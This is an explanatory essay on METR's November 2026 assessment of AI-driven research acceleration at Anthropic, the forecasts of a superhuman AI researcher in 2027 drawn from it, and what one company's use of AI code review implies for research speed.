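One alternative to timing individual tasks is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR staff did this at Anthropic over eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

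The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase.

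The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

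METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the 12-fold gain is real, the company as a whole could be speeding up much less. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.7 times faster.

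### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, takes METR's estimate as its main new evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier pace. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Starting from METR's 1.4 instead of 2 would give only about 1.3.

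The group then asks when a company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Its authors all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Lifland and colleagues' most detailed method uses a model that simulates many possible futures. They keep only the futures in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in those futures is February 2027. But in August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive author's version of the model. The February date therefore comes from futures that were very unlikely under the model, and they have not settled on why the model was wrong.

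Simpler methods give later dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, points to July or September 2027. Extending staff's reports of their own speed-up points to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates such a speed-up for coding by subtracting 1 from it and assuming that the remainder doubles at regular intervals, so a twofold speed-up becomes threefold after one interval and fivefold after two. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could shift more than one of the dates.

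The main complaint about METR's report is that outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report "is missing too much", and other critics point out that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

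Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The agreement between Anthropic and METR is only modest support for their estimates, because both draw on the same internal data.

METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in research that requires judgment. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. On the other hand, progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing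 power or data would stop this acceleration within 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Some readers accept the measurement but not the forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. The disagreement is partly about what AI assistance leads to. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. METR's interviews at Anthropic don't settle this, since staff said AI mostly assists researchers but may soon do more by itself.

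### Where Runway fits in

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Runway's experience suggests that a company can remove much of the wait for human review, at least for changes it considers low or medium risk. In terms of Amdahl's law, AI review and approval increase *f*, the share of the work that gets faster.

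The effect on research could still be small. Suppose, generously, that all of Runway's pull requests were for research, that AI caused the entire doubling in weekly merges, and that each merge was as useful as before. Under Kwa's first formula, doubling the amount of code would multiply output per researcher by 1.41. With the same computing power, research would progress about 1.21 times as fast.

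Runway's low revert rate may not carry over to research code either. Engineers can undo a faulty change to the upload page, and customers can try again. But if a change to the training code silently mislabels a tenth of the video clips, the model may train for weeks before anyone notices. The company could then revert the change, but it would have to pay for the training again.
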